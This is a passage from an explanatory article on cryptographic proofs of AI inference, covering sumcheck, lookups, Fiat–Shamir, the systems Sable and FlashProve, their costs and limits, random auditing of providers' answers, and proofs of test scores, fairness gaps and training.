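Real inputs are not all 1, so the polynomial in a real sumcheck is the product of one polynomial for the weights and another for the inputs, and each message has degree 2. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 32,768 (2¹⁵) terms takes 15 rounds. With 15 rounds of degree 2, the bound is 30/|F|. With Sable's 31-bit prime, that would be about one in 71 million, which is too high when a computer can make many attempts. Solberg therefore draws the challenges from a larger field built on the same prime, with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which reduces the bound to about 2⁻¹¹⁹.

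Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns produces nearly 17 million entries, which the company can prove together by treating the product matrix as a polynomial, as it did with the four weights. The checker picks a random point, and the polynomial's value there is a single sum of 4,096 terms, which sumcheck handles in 12 rounds. For this part of the proof, the checker reads 12 messages of three numbers each, while ordinary multiplication of the matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications.

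The sumcheck ends with two claims, each about the value of a polynomial at a random point. The first is about the layer's weights, and the company leaves that claim until it opens the commitment. The second is about the layer's inputs, which are the outputs of the previous layer, so the company proves it with another sumcheck on that layer. Sable's proof thus starts at the answer and works back to the prompt.

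### Table lookups for the non-linear steps

Between matrix multiplications, a language model applies functions that are hard to express as additions and multiplications. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. The company can instead list every permitted input and its correct output in a public table, then prove that each input-output pair it used is in the table. The work this takes depends on the number of lookups and the size of the table (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). Sable's table has 2²⁶ rows, or about 67 million.

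Sable proves the lookups with a method called LogUp. A random challenge first compresses each pair into one number. Suppose that the rows of a tiny table become 5, 8 and 9, and that the computation used the first row twice and the last row once. The company reports these counts, and the checker picks another random number, α. The company must then show that

1/(α − 5) + 1/(α − 5) + 1/(α − 9) = 2/(α − 5) + 0/(α − 8) + 1/(α − 9).

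If the company used a false pair that compresses to 7, the left side would contain the term 1/(α − 7). No row of the table produces that term, so the two sides would be equal for only a few values of α. Both sides are sums, so the company can prove the equation with more sumchecks.

The method can fail at a large scale. Adding 101 copies of any number gives zero modulo 101, so a company could use the same false pair 101 times without affecting the equation. A run of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) through Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, needs about 700 billion lookups, hundreds of times Sable's prime. Solberg splits them into chunks of at most about 1.07 billion, so that no false pair can occur often enough in any chunk to cancel out.

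### Opening the commitment at random points

The checker still has to confirm that f(4, 5) = 43 without seeing the weights. This value is a combination of all four of them:

43 = 12 × 0 − 16 × 2 − 15 × 3 + 20 × 6.

The multipliers 12, −16, −15 and 20 depend only on the challenges. None of them is zero, so a change to any single weight would change the result.

In Sable, the company opens the commitment by folding the encoded list. It uses a random challenge to combine pairs of entries into a list half as long, commits to the new list, and repeats this until the list is short enough to send in full. A sumcheck run alongside the folding ties the final list to the claimed value. The checker then picks random positions, receives the entries there with their hashes, and confirms that each list follows from the one before. Because of the encoding, a company that folded different weights would leave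 errors across a large share of the positions. If each position checked has an even chance of exposing the fraud, the probability that 100 checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

### Replacing the checker's challenges with a hash

In the exchange described so far, the checker must be present to send each challenge. In the *Fiat–Shamir* method, the company gets the challenges from a hash function instead. It hashes the commitment, the input, the output and its first message to get the first challenge, adds its second message to get the next, and so on. The company can then write the whole exchange to a file. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies this method to a version of a DeepSeek model. It also nests proofs inside other proofs so that the final proof has a constant size.

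The company must fix each message before it learns the challenge. Suppose it wants to pass off 12 as the sum and knows the first challenge will be 4. It can send 77X + 18. The values at 0 and 1 are 18 and 95, which add up to 113, or 12 modulo 101. At 4 the message gives 326, which is 23 modulo 101, the true value for the next round. The company can then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the checker will accept a false sum. The definition of zero knowledge requires that somebody without the weights be able to write a realistic transcript, and she can do so in the same way, by picking the challenges first and fitting the messages to them.

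The hash normally prevents this, because changing the message changes the challenge. But if a programmer omits the claimed output from the hash, the company may be able to choose the output after seeing the challenges.

The company can also try many messages in private and keep one that happens to work. In the four-weight example, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, so the company would need about 50 attempts to cheat. Real systems therefore need extremely small error rates. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ per round for Sable, so a company that computed 2⁶⁴ hashes would have a chance of roughly one in 550 billion. This figure accounts for a small puzzle that the company must solve, using about a billion hashes, before it learns which positions to reveal. An honest company solves the puzzle once per proof, but a cheating company must solve it again for each new set of positions.

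### Keeping the weights hidden

The proof in the worked example is not zero-knowledge. From the first message, 5X + 3, the checker learns that two of the weights add up to 3 and the other two add up to 8. The opening gives her another equation, and with enough equations she could solve for all the weights. Sable has the same weakness, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to expose a secret model. He therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models.

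Zero-knowledge systems add random numbers to conceal the real ones. For example, the company can commit to a second, random polynomial and run the sumcheck on a random combination of it and the real one, so that its messages look random but the sum can still be checked. The company also masks the entries it reveals from the encoded weights. In FlashProve, this protection lasts for at most 688,127 batches of requests per commitment, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. The company must then publish a new commitment.

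### Why checking is cheap, and who can do it

The company has to run the model, record the intermediate values and commit to them. The record of Sable's 16,384-token run contains about 600 billion numbers. The checker looks at only a small sample of the committed entries. Doubling the length of a sum doubles the company's work but adds only one round for the checker. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that checking a FlashProve proof takes around 20 seconds on an ordinary processor.

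After the Fiat–Shamir step, the proof is a file that anyone can check without a secret or help from the company. The customer can check it today, and a court can check it again in five years, even if the company has deleted the model. Some methods that need less computation compare a fingerprint of the model's internal signals with a fresh run, but they require the checker to have the weights.

The court needs the original commitment, the input and the output. A customer who asked about her health might not want a journalist to read the question, but a company could design the statement so that a commitment hides the input too. The hash function must also remain secure. If somebody learns to break it in 2035, a proof reliably dated to 2026 will still be good evidence, but an undated one could be a forgery. According to Razzaq, Anthropic says that FlashProve's hash-based design will withstand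 quantum computers.

### Three proof systems and what they prove

For a chatbot, the statement "the model turns x into y" leaves out several details. To account for random token choices, Solberg writes it as y = F(W, x, r), where r is a seed that the provider did not choose. The provider may also add instructions that the customer never sees, or cut a reply short to save money. Three systems from November 2026 handle these details differently. The third, FlashProve-Next, is by an independent researcher (Song, 2026).

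| System | What a valid proof shows | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | By default, that one token is the model's most likely continuation of a text of up to 1,024 tokens; optionally, that every token in a stored reply passes a looser test | Yes |
| Sable | That the entire reply follows from the prompt and the seed, including its stopping point | No |
| FlashProve-Next | That the shares of faulty computation and of rule-breaking tokens are each below a published limit, by default half | Intended to; part of the argument is unfinished for its newest version |

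FlashProve does not check random sampling, and its proof is still valid for a reply that the provider has cut short. FlashProve-Next covers hidden instructions by committing to them along with the weights. It also avoids the integer version, which Song argues is not the model that providers serve, but it has to tolerate some errors. With the default error limit, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song set this limit to catch wholesale substitution, which makes nearly all of a reply's computation faulty, and a provider can choose a stricter limit at a higher cost.

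A proof also does not identify the machine that produced the reply. Song describes the claim as possession of a valid record of the computation, which the company could have created after the reply. A company that first used a cheap model would still have to run the expensive one to create that record, and the proof would work only if the expensive model's rules allowed the reply.

### What soundness depends on

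Soundness depends first on cryptographic assumptions. It must be infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, and the usual analysis of Fiat–Shamir treats the hash function's outputs as truly random. Some proof systems also use a secret number during KeyGen, and anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs. Hash-based systems such as FlashProve do not need one. These assumptions are probably a customer's smallest risk, because banks and governments already depend on the same kinds of hash functions.

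Errors are more likely to come from translating the model into equations. If a programmer forgets to limit the remainder in the rounding step, the equations no longer describe the model. The company can then supply any quotient it likes, and Verify will accept the proof even though the cryptography is working correctly.

The code must also be correct, because a customer runs a program, not the protocol described in a paper. Researchers have found flaws in proof systems that were already in use.

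FlashProve's developers addressed part of this problem with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They used it to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. That verifier is slow, so everyday users run a faster one in C++. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. However, an attacker would look for proofs that the tests didn't cover.

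No part of the prover is formally verified, but customers don't rely on it for soundness, which must hold even against a company that writes its own prover. A bug in the prover could hurt the provider by making valid proofs fail or leaking information about the weights, but it could not make a sound verifier accept a false statement. The C++ verifier is the weak point for customers. Anyone with a lot at stake, such as a court examining a single disputed answer, can run the slower Lean verifier instead.

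Lean also cannot check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match. People have to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and Anthropic supplies a visual tool to help. Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's developers, also used Anthropic's model Claude to formalize thirty pages of new arguments about another proof tool. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the result as strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions.

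The phrase "formally verified" can also cover less than a buyer expects. SP1 is a system for proving that ordinary computer programs ran correctly. According to an Ethereum Foundation document, an announcement about SP1 used the word "correctness", although the work had established only the soundness of certain instructions. A customer should ask which part of a system the theorem covers and whether she will run that part.

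Verifying fast code like FlashProve's C++ verifier may soon be practical too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. For FlashProve, someone would have to prove that the C++ verifier never accepts a proof that the Lean verifier would reject.

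## What proofs cost and how the proved model differs from the served one

A company will attach proofs to its answers only if it can afford to produce them. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a language model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved whole generated replies, but from much smaller models. Xia and colleagues list its speed as 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. By November 2026, Sable and FlashProve could handle models of the size that companies sell, using a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models.

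| | zkLLM (2024) | Sable (November 2026) | FlashProve (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights |
| GPU | A100 | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 |
| Proving time | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | About 223 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens |
| Time per weight used and token | 30.2 picoseconds | 0.69 picoseconds | 0.56 picoseconds |
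| Proof size | Under 0.2 MB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No | Yes |

Per weight and token, the two newer systems are roughly 50 times as fast as zkLLM. Some of the speedup comes from better chips, since Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's and runs them at a higher clock speed. Sable also saves work by not hiding the weights.

FlashProve's reported speed of about 110 tokens per second counts every token in the text that the model processes, but by default each proof checks only the one token that follows. The prover therefore takes 223 seconds to check 24 tokens, one for each text in the batch.

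FlashProve also processes far fewer tokens per second without a batch. Razzaq reports 17.41 for a single text, so a customer who wants one proof immediately waits about a minute. In a batch of 24, she waits nearly four minutes, but her proof uses about nine seconds of GPU time. The company must first spend 39 minutes committing to the weights. Xia and colleagues also list a company's blog post that reports 53 tokens per second for a system called Attestable, on a single text from a 31-billion-weight model. They warn that all such figures come from different hardware, security levels and input lengths.

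### Proving a reply compared with producing it

Solberg reports that proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Solberg's factor is lower partly because he compares the proof with his own program for running the integer version, which is slower than the software that companies use. Compared with SGLang, a widely used serving program, the factor for Sable is about 90.

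Comparing a proof with a slow program can make the proof's overhead look small. With another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable's factor falls to 17 for a 4,096-token text, largely because Solberg's program takes 201 milliseconds to write each token, about five times as long as with a bigger model. If the comparison covers only the time to read the text, the factor is 41.

According to Song, FlashProve's developers also compared proving time with the time a model takes to read text. A model reads a text in one pass but writes its reply one token at a time. Solberg's program, for example, takes 1.3 seconds to read about 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5, then 37 milliseconds to write each token. The true factor is therefore probably lower than 70 for requests with long replies.

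At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, and one of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. Producing the shorter reply with SGLang would cost about 0.07 cents. A company that proved every answer would need dozens of times as many GPUs, which no competitive business would buy voluntarily, but it could easily afford to prove one disputed answer to a court. Trusted execution environments add far less to the cost, but customers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

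The proofs also take up a lot of storage. A company that answered a million requests a day and proved every answer with Sable would produce about 141 terabytes of proofs daily. Solberg plans to shrink the proofs by adding a second proof that the first one passes the check, but he has built only some of the parts.

### Where the work comes from

GPUs run language models quickly because they have special circuits for multiplying numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Proofs use field elements of 31 to 256 bits, and multiplying two 256-bit elements takes many smaller operations. According to Xia and colleagues, provers did not use these circuits until very recently.

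The number of intermediate values matters as much as their size. When a company only runs a model, the GPU can discard most of these values once the next layer has used them, but a prover has to account for nearly all of them. For a text of 4,096 tokens, Sable commits to about 83 billion numbers in addition to the weights, roughly 20 million per token, and has to encode and hash them all. It also looks up 108 billion values in its table. The numbers do not fit in the GPU's memory, so Sable works through the model layer by layer and recomputes values it cannot store.

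Sable opens its commitment to the weights only once per proof, however many texts the proof covers, so proving four texts of 4,096 tokens together took only 2.74 times as long as proving one. Long texts take more time per token to prove because language models compare each token with all the earlier ones, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A single text of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long to prove as four shorter texts with the same total length, and one of about 32,000 tokens exceeded the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory. FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, fewer than in many of the documents people paste into a chatbot.

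FlashProve can handle such a large model because Llama 4 Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. The work of proving depends mainly on the 17 billion weights each token uses, out of 400 billion in total.

Better software would help, but probably not enough to make proofs fast. Solberg estimated from the chip's speed and the number of operations that the 4,096-token proof should take about 38 seconds, compared with the 92.5 he measured. Even that would be more than 30 times as long as producing the reply with SGLang.

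### Why the proof covers a rewritten model

Language models compute with *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

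A GPU adds thousands of such numbers in whatever order is fastest. The order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other customers' requests the GPU is handling. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and the rest of the reply may then change too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software give different outputs on different GPUs, even when the model always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same problem in commercial services and in models that people run on their own machines.

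Sable and FlashProve avoid this problem by proving the integer version, but that version differs slightly from the model the developer trained and tested.

Solberg measured the difference by giving both versions of Qwen2.5 the same Wikipedia articles and comparing their most likely next token at almost 300,000 positions. The two versions disagreed at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's developers ran a similar test on two sets of text, and their integer version disagreed with the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one and 9.4% in the other. These lower rates do not show that FlashProve's conversion is better, because the tests used different models and texts.

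Companies already accept such changes when they compress models to save money. A common 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen2.5 differed from the original at 4.5% of positions, about a third of the rate for Sable's integer version.

Choosing a different token does not necessarily make an answer worse. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Sable's integer version answered 81.8% of questions correctly, against 83.2% for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0% against 88.6%. FlashProve's developers did not run such tests, so customers cannot yet tell how much FlashProve's conversion affects answer quality.

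Greater precision would narrow the gap but make proofs slower to produce. Solberg traced 37% of the loss in predictive accuracy to one step in which the integer version stores certain values in 8 bits. He estimates that using 12 bits there would increase the proving time by 30% for a text of 4,096 tokens and by 68% for one of 16,384.

### Which version should the company serve?

If the company serves the integer version, each proof covers exactly the model that produced the answer. Customers get a slightly weaker model, and the company has to repeat its published tests, because the scores in its system card come from the original. An auditor also has to test the integer version and sign its commitment. If she signs a report on the original instead, a customer with a valid proof will know only that the answer came from a close approximation of the audited model.

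If the company keeps serving the original and uses the integer version only for proofs, it won't be able to prove some honest answers. If the two versions disagreed at 13.7% of positions, with each disagreement independent of the others, they would agree on an entire 20-token reply only about 5% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since a model is usually more certain about its own replies than about encyclopaedia articles, but it falls as replies get longer, and they often run to hundreds of tokens.

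A company whose proof fails could blame rounding, and a customer would struggle to tell whether that was true. A cheaper model also agrees with the original on many tokens, so a few differences could come from either rounding or a substituted model. Song points out that whether a proof succeeds depends partly on hidden values inside the model, so every failure reveals a little about them, which is a problem for companies that keep their weights secret.

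The bank hardly faces this choice. Its decision trees compare quantities such as income with fixed thresholds, and a programmer can rewrite those comparisons in whole numbers without changing any decision. Rounding is mainly a problem for large neural networks.

### Proving samples of the original computation

FlashProve-Next, Song's system, avoids the integer version. The company serves its usual model and records the values that pass between blocks of the computation. After the reply is finished, it commits to these records and proves only a random sample of the blocks. Each proof shows that a block's recorded output follows from its recorded inputs, to within the rounding error that the chip could cause. Because every check starts from recorded values, errors cannot build up from one block to the next. In Song's tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed matrix blocks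 failed.

If at least half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss the errors is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song assumes that a cheating company could make up to 2⁶⁴ attempts, which raises its total chance of success to about 2⁻⁴¹. The proof takes 105 samples from each of three groups of checks, or 315 in all.

This guarantee does not cover errors below the default limit of 50%. With a limit of 10%, the system needs 2,073 samples and the proof costs about 6.6 times as much.

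Song's guarantee also excludes some forms of cheating. For example, a company could blank out the model's internal record of the prompt after the first few layers while keeping nearly every block consistent with its neighbours. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, but considers it too exotic to justify a resource-intensive defence. That seems optimistic for a system that assumes a dishonest provider, because a company that finds such a trick once can use it on every request.

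FlashProve-Next is also still slow. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a reply from a model with 0.6 billion weights. Sable takes far less time for a model 50 times as large, but it doesn't hide the weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The company commits to all the internal values from a run of the model. The checker picks one output number at random and recomputes it from the values that feed into it, then picks one of those values at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input. The checker follows a whole path because two models' values tend to differ noticeably only in the later layers, so a single check in an early layer would often miss a substitution.

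The test takes the company milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. In experiments on Llama 2 and an image classifier, it never missed a model that behaved very differently from the promised one. But the evidence that it resists cheating comes from experiments, not a mathematical proof, and each check reveals some of the weights. If a bank retrained its model slightly so that the model refused a few more applicants from one group, it might well pass the test.

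### Checking a random sample of answers

A company can also save money by producing full proofs for only some of its answers. If a fraction q of the answers comes from another model, and a checker picks n answers at random, she picks at least one of the substituted answers with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 1% of a company's answers come from another model, someone who checks 300 proofs will catch at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the company substitutes one answer in 1,000, the same chance requires about 3,000 proofs. If it substitutes half, five proofs are enough.

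The number of proofs needed hardly depends on how many answers the company gives. A company that answers 30,000 requests a day has to prove 1% of its answers to reach 300 proofs. Because each proof costs 70 to 95 times as much as inference, this adds 70 to 95% to its GPU bill. A company that answers three million requests a day also needs 300 proofs, but they add less than 1% to its bill. A single H100 running FlashProve could produce them in about 48 minutes, and one processor thread could check them in under two hours. Random checking therefore suits large providers best. A small provider could spread its 300 proofs over a month, but a substitution might then go undetected for several weeks.

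The 95% figure assumes that a proof always exposes a substituted answer. FlashProve's default proof does not, because it checks only one token, and a cheaper model often picks the same one. If the two models agree on 80% of tokens, each proof of a substituted answer has a 20% chance of exposing it, and 300 proofs give about a 45% chance of catching the company. The checker would need about 1,500 proofs to reach 95% again.

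False alarms are a bigger problem if the company serves the original model. At FlashProve's lower rate of disagreement, 6.8%, an honest company would fail about 20 of 300 one-token checks because of rounding alone, and the number would typically vary by about four between samples. Using a cheaper model for 1% of the answers would add at most three failures on average, too few for the checker to notice. Random checking at this level works only if the company serves the integer version, or if the test can distinguish rounding differences from a cheaper model's answers.

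### Choosing the answers to check

The checker has to choose which answers to check after the company has committed to them. A company that knew in advance which requests she would check could use the promised model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest, and every proof would still be valid.

Suppose instead that at midnight the company publishes a Merkle root that commits it to all of the day's requests and answers. The checker waits for this commitment before drawing 300 random positions. The company then opens those entries and proves each answer. The checker has to count a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise the company could report a technical fault whenever she drew a substituted answer.

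The company must not be able to control which answers are drawn for checking. Picking them with a hash of the day's log, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, avoids waiting for the checker, but it lets the company reorder the log in private until the hash picks only honest answers. If the company substitutes 1% of its answers, a random draw of 300 misses all the substitutes about one time in 20, so this would take about 20 tries. FlashProve-Next can also take its random numbers from an outside source. Song then assumes far fewer attempts by the company and accepts a higher chance of error, which together reduce the number of samples from 315 to 153.

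A dishonest company could also leave substituted answers out of the log. Customers can detect this by checking the log for their own answers, provided the company signed each answer when it sent it. The company might instead pad the log with copies of honest answers. If it added nine copies for every genuine entry, the share of substituted answers would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and 300 proofs would have only a 26% chance of catching one. The checker should therefore compare the size of the log with the number of requests the company billed.

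Random checks protect customers as a group, but they are unlikely to include the case of any one applicant whom the bank refused using the wrong model. She therefore needs a right to demand a proof of the bank's decision on her application. The bank could produce that proof after she complains, as long as it has kept her application and the weights it committed to.

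## Proving test scores and training claims

A proof of a single decision can show an applicant that the bank's committed model refused her, but not that the model is 95% accurate or approves two groups at similar rates. Those claims are about thousands of decisions, so the bank can support them by proving every decision on a test set and then proving the total. Claims about how a company trained its model are harder to prove.

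### From single answers to a score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that proves test scores for many types of model. The provider publishes a hash of its model's weights, runs the model on each test case, and produces a proof that the model with those weights gives that output for that input. Anyone with the correct answers can check the proofs and count how many outputs are right.

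Suppose the bank's test set contains 1,000 past loans and its model is right about 950 of them. The bank publishes 1,000 proofs, all with the same hash. If it leaves out loans the model got wrong, a checker will notice the missing proofs, and if it uses a better model for the hard ones, the hashes won't match.

If the bank publishes all the outputs, a competitor could use them to train a copy of the model. The bank can instead produce one more proof, which checks the other 1,000 proofs and releases only the score. But individual outputs let outsiders investigate questions that nobody planned for, such as whether a face recognition system is less accurate for some groups. A regulator that accepts scores without individual outputs should at least ask for a separate score for each group.

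| Model | Weights | Time to prove one answer | Time for 1,000 answers on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | Under 2 minutes |
| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | 80 | 2.9 s | 48 minutes |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 52 minutes |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 10 hours |
| nanoGPT (a tiny modern language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 32 days |

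South and colleagues report the times for single answers. For nanoGPT, each proof covers only one token, and the prover needs a 219-gigabyte file of parameters. Checking the proof takes less than three seconds.

Proving a language model's outputs now takes much less computation. FlashProve needs about nine seconds of GPU time per token, so it could prove the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions in under three hours on one GPU. Tests with long answers are still difficult. In a programming test, for example, a provider that wants to keep the code its model writes secret must also prove that the code ran and gave the right results.

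A provider can keep the test set secret and still prove its model's score on it. South and colleagues point out that such a score means nothing by itself, but it could be used to show that a new model does better than an old one on the same hidden questions.

### Proving a gap in approval rates

The bank's other claim is that its approval rates for two groups, A and B, differ by at most 3 percentage points. The gap is

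| P(approved, given group A) − P(approved, given group B) |.

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, describe how to prove that this gap is below a public limit. The bank proves its decision on each application in a test set. As it goes along, it keeps hidden counts of the applicants in each group, N_A and N_B, and of the approvals, c_A and c_B. It then proves that c_A/N_A and c_B/N_B differ by no more than the limit, θ. To avoid fractions, it can prove the equivalent statement

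| c_A × N_B − c_B × N_A | ≤ θ × N_A × N_B.

Suppose a bank claims that its approval rates for two groups differ by at most 3 percentage points. In the test set, it approves 6,100 of 10,000 applicants from group A (61%) and 4,720 of 8,000 from group B (59%). Multiplied by 10,000 × 8,000, or 80 million, the gap is 1.6 million and the 3-point limit is 2.4 million, so the claim is true for this test set. The auditor learns that the gap is within 3 points but not what the approval rates are.

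These proofs take little computing time for small models. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proved the decisions of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on all 45,222 records of a census data set in 5.4 seconds on a laptop. The proof for a small neural network took 40 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that needs no test set. The provider proves an upper bound on the gap, calculated from the weights and summary statistics about the population. Producing such a proof for a network with 47 million weights took 343 seconds. However, the bounds are too loose to provide any information about the actual gap, which can't exceed 1 (100 percentage points). For three networks trained on German credit data, the bounds were between 301 and 2,022.

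Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the bound as a score for comparing models of the same design. Their own results suggest caution even for this use, because two networks trained on the census data scored 57.0 and 54.8 although their actual gaps were 9.5 and 0.7 points. A regulator could not have told from the scores that the second was so much fairer. Counting decisions is the better method wherever a provider has the resources for it.

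A count still depends on the test set, and the bank could choose one that does not resemble its applicants. Franzese and colleagues address this by also auditing real decisions. Each applicant sends the auditor a hash of her application and the bank's decision. The bank later proves the gap across all these decisions, and the auditor picks 3,800 at random from each group for a closer check. For each of these, the bank must prove that the decision came from the certified model and that the record matches the applicant's hash. If the bank has cheated enough to change the gap by ε, the auditor catches it with probability of at least

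1 − (1 − ε/2)³⁸⁰⁰.

A bank that hides one percentage point has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection, and one that hides a quarter of a point has just under a 1% chance. In tests with a logistic regression, the audit took about 83 minutes and added a quarter of a second to each applicant's request.

Franzese and colleagues assume that applicants tell the truth and that the bank cannot invent applicants. The bank must also know which group each person belongs to, though the law may not let it ask. But auditing real decisions has a big advantage for this claim, because the bank knows at once whether it approved someone, whereas it may take years to learn whether that person repaid.

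Group averages reveal little about any one person, so *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a certificate of how consistently the model treats people similar to her. Producing one takes about four minutes for a network with only 130 weights, according to Franzese and colleagues.

### Proving what a model learned from

Test scores cannot prove or disprove some claims about a model's training. For example, a company may say that it used no copyrighted photographs, or a bank may say that it never trained its model on applicants' postcodes.

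The first practical proofs of training covered only logistic regression. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) reports an overhead of about 4,000 times for a 4-gigabyte data set. Policharla gives the example of American health insurers, which may base premiums only on location, age, tobacco use, type of plan and whether the plan covers dependants. A proof of training could show that an insurer's model used nothing else. He warns that this would not be enough, since facts such as age and location can reveal a person's sex or race.

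*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to neural networks with a system called ZKAudit, which works in four steps.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to each training example.
2. Public random numbers decide the order in which training uses the examples, so the provider can't influence the model by choosing the order.
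3. The provider trains the model and proves each step, showing that the new weights follow from the old weights and the next examples.
4. The provider publishes a commitment to the final weights.

An outsider can then send the provider a question written as a program. The provider runs the program on the committed data and weights and returns the answer with a proof. For instance, a photographer could ask whether any training image closely resembles one of hers.

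Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on image classifiers with a few million weights and on a small system that recommends films. Training in whole-number arithmetic reduced the classifiers' accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Proving a training run cost as little as $282 in rented computing if the provider accepted a loss of accuracy of up to one point. A copyright check on 1,020 photographs of flowers cost $108. Estimating a film's rank among the system's recommendations to within one point cost $10.59, and a similar audit would help someone who suspects that a platform is ranking her work too low. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 and involved training the film model twice to see how a change would affect its recommendations.

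These prices don't apply to large language models. Another system took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a network with 10 million weights, so proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months. Language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights.

Even a complete proof of training may not cover all the data used to train a model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues let the provider start from a public model that someone else has trained, and in their image experiments they adapted existing models to new tasks. The proof then covers only the later training. A photographer could receive a valid proof that none of the 1,020 flower pictures resembles hers, even if the original developer had trained on her work.

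The proof also does not show where the committed data came from. The bank could invent 10,000 loans, commit to them and train on them as promised. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit doesn't protect against manipulated data, and that an auditor needs other evidence that the data is valid.

Luck and colleagues suggest that every person in a data set could sign their own record, so that the provider could prove that each record came from a different person. They leave doing this efficiently to later work. The bank would probably find it simpler to have a credit bureau sign the loan records. The public would then have to trust the bureau, and the bank could still leave out genuine loans that it didn't want the model to learn from.

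### Testing the finished model instead

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove each training step. It proves the finished model's test score and does not cover training, although "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training". The developer commits to the model before the auditor picks texts to test it on, then proves the model's score on those texts. The auditor decides in advance what the score measures, which could be how well the model predicts the next token, how much its performance differs between two groups of texts, or how it responds to harmful requests.

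Suppose a developer says it has trained a model specially for medicine. The auditor picks recent medical articles, and the developer proves the model's *loss* on them, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which extra training on biomedical papers reduced the loss from 1.32 to 0.99, so a real improvement should be easy to see. But a good score would not show whether the developer had used licensed journals or pirated copies. An unusually low loss on one article might suggest that the model had memorized it, although widely quoted passages are also easy to predict.

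Liang and colleagues report short proving times. For a text of 512 tokens, they give 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added these figures up from separate timings of the main operations on synthetic data, so a complete proof for a real model may take longer.

| System | What a valid proof shows | What it leaves open about the data |
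|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | The committed model's score on a stated test set | Who chose the test set, and whether the model had already seen it |
| Franzese and colleagues | That the approval gap is within a limit, on a test set and on real applications | Whether the applications are genuine and truthful |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | That the weights came from training on committed data, with answers to questions about that data | Where the data came from, and what any earlier model had learned from |
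| Liang and colleagues | The committed model's score on texts the auditor picked afterwards | What the developer trained on |

Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading their certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance or safety.

### Commit first, then draw the test

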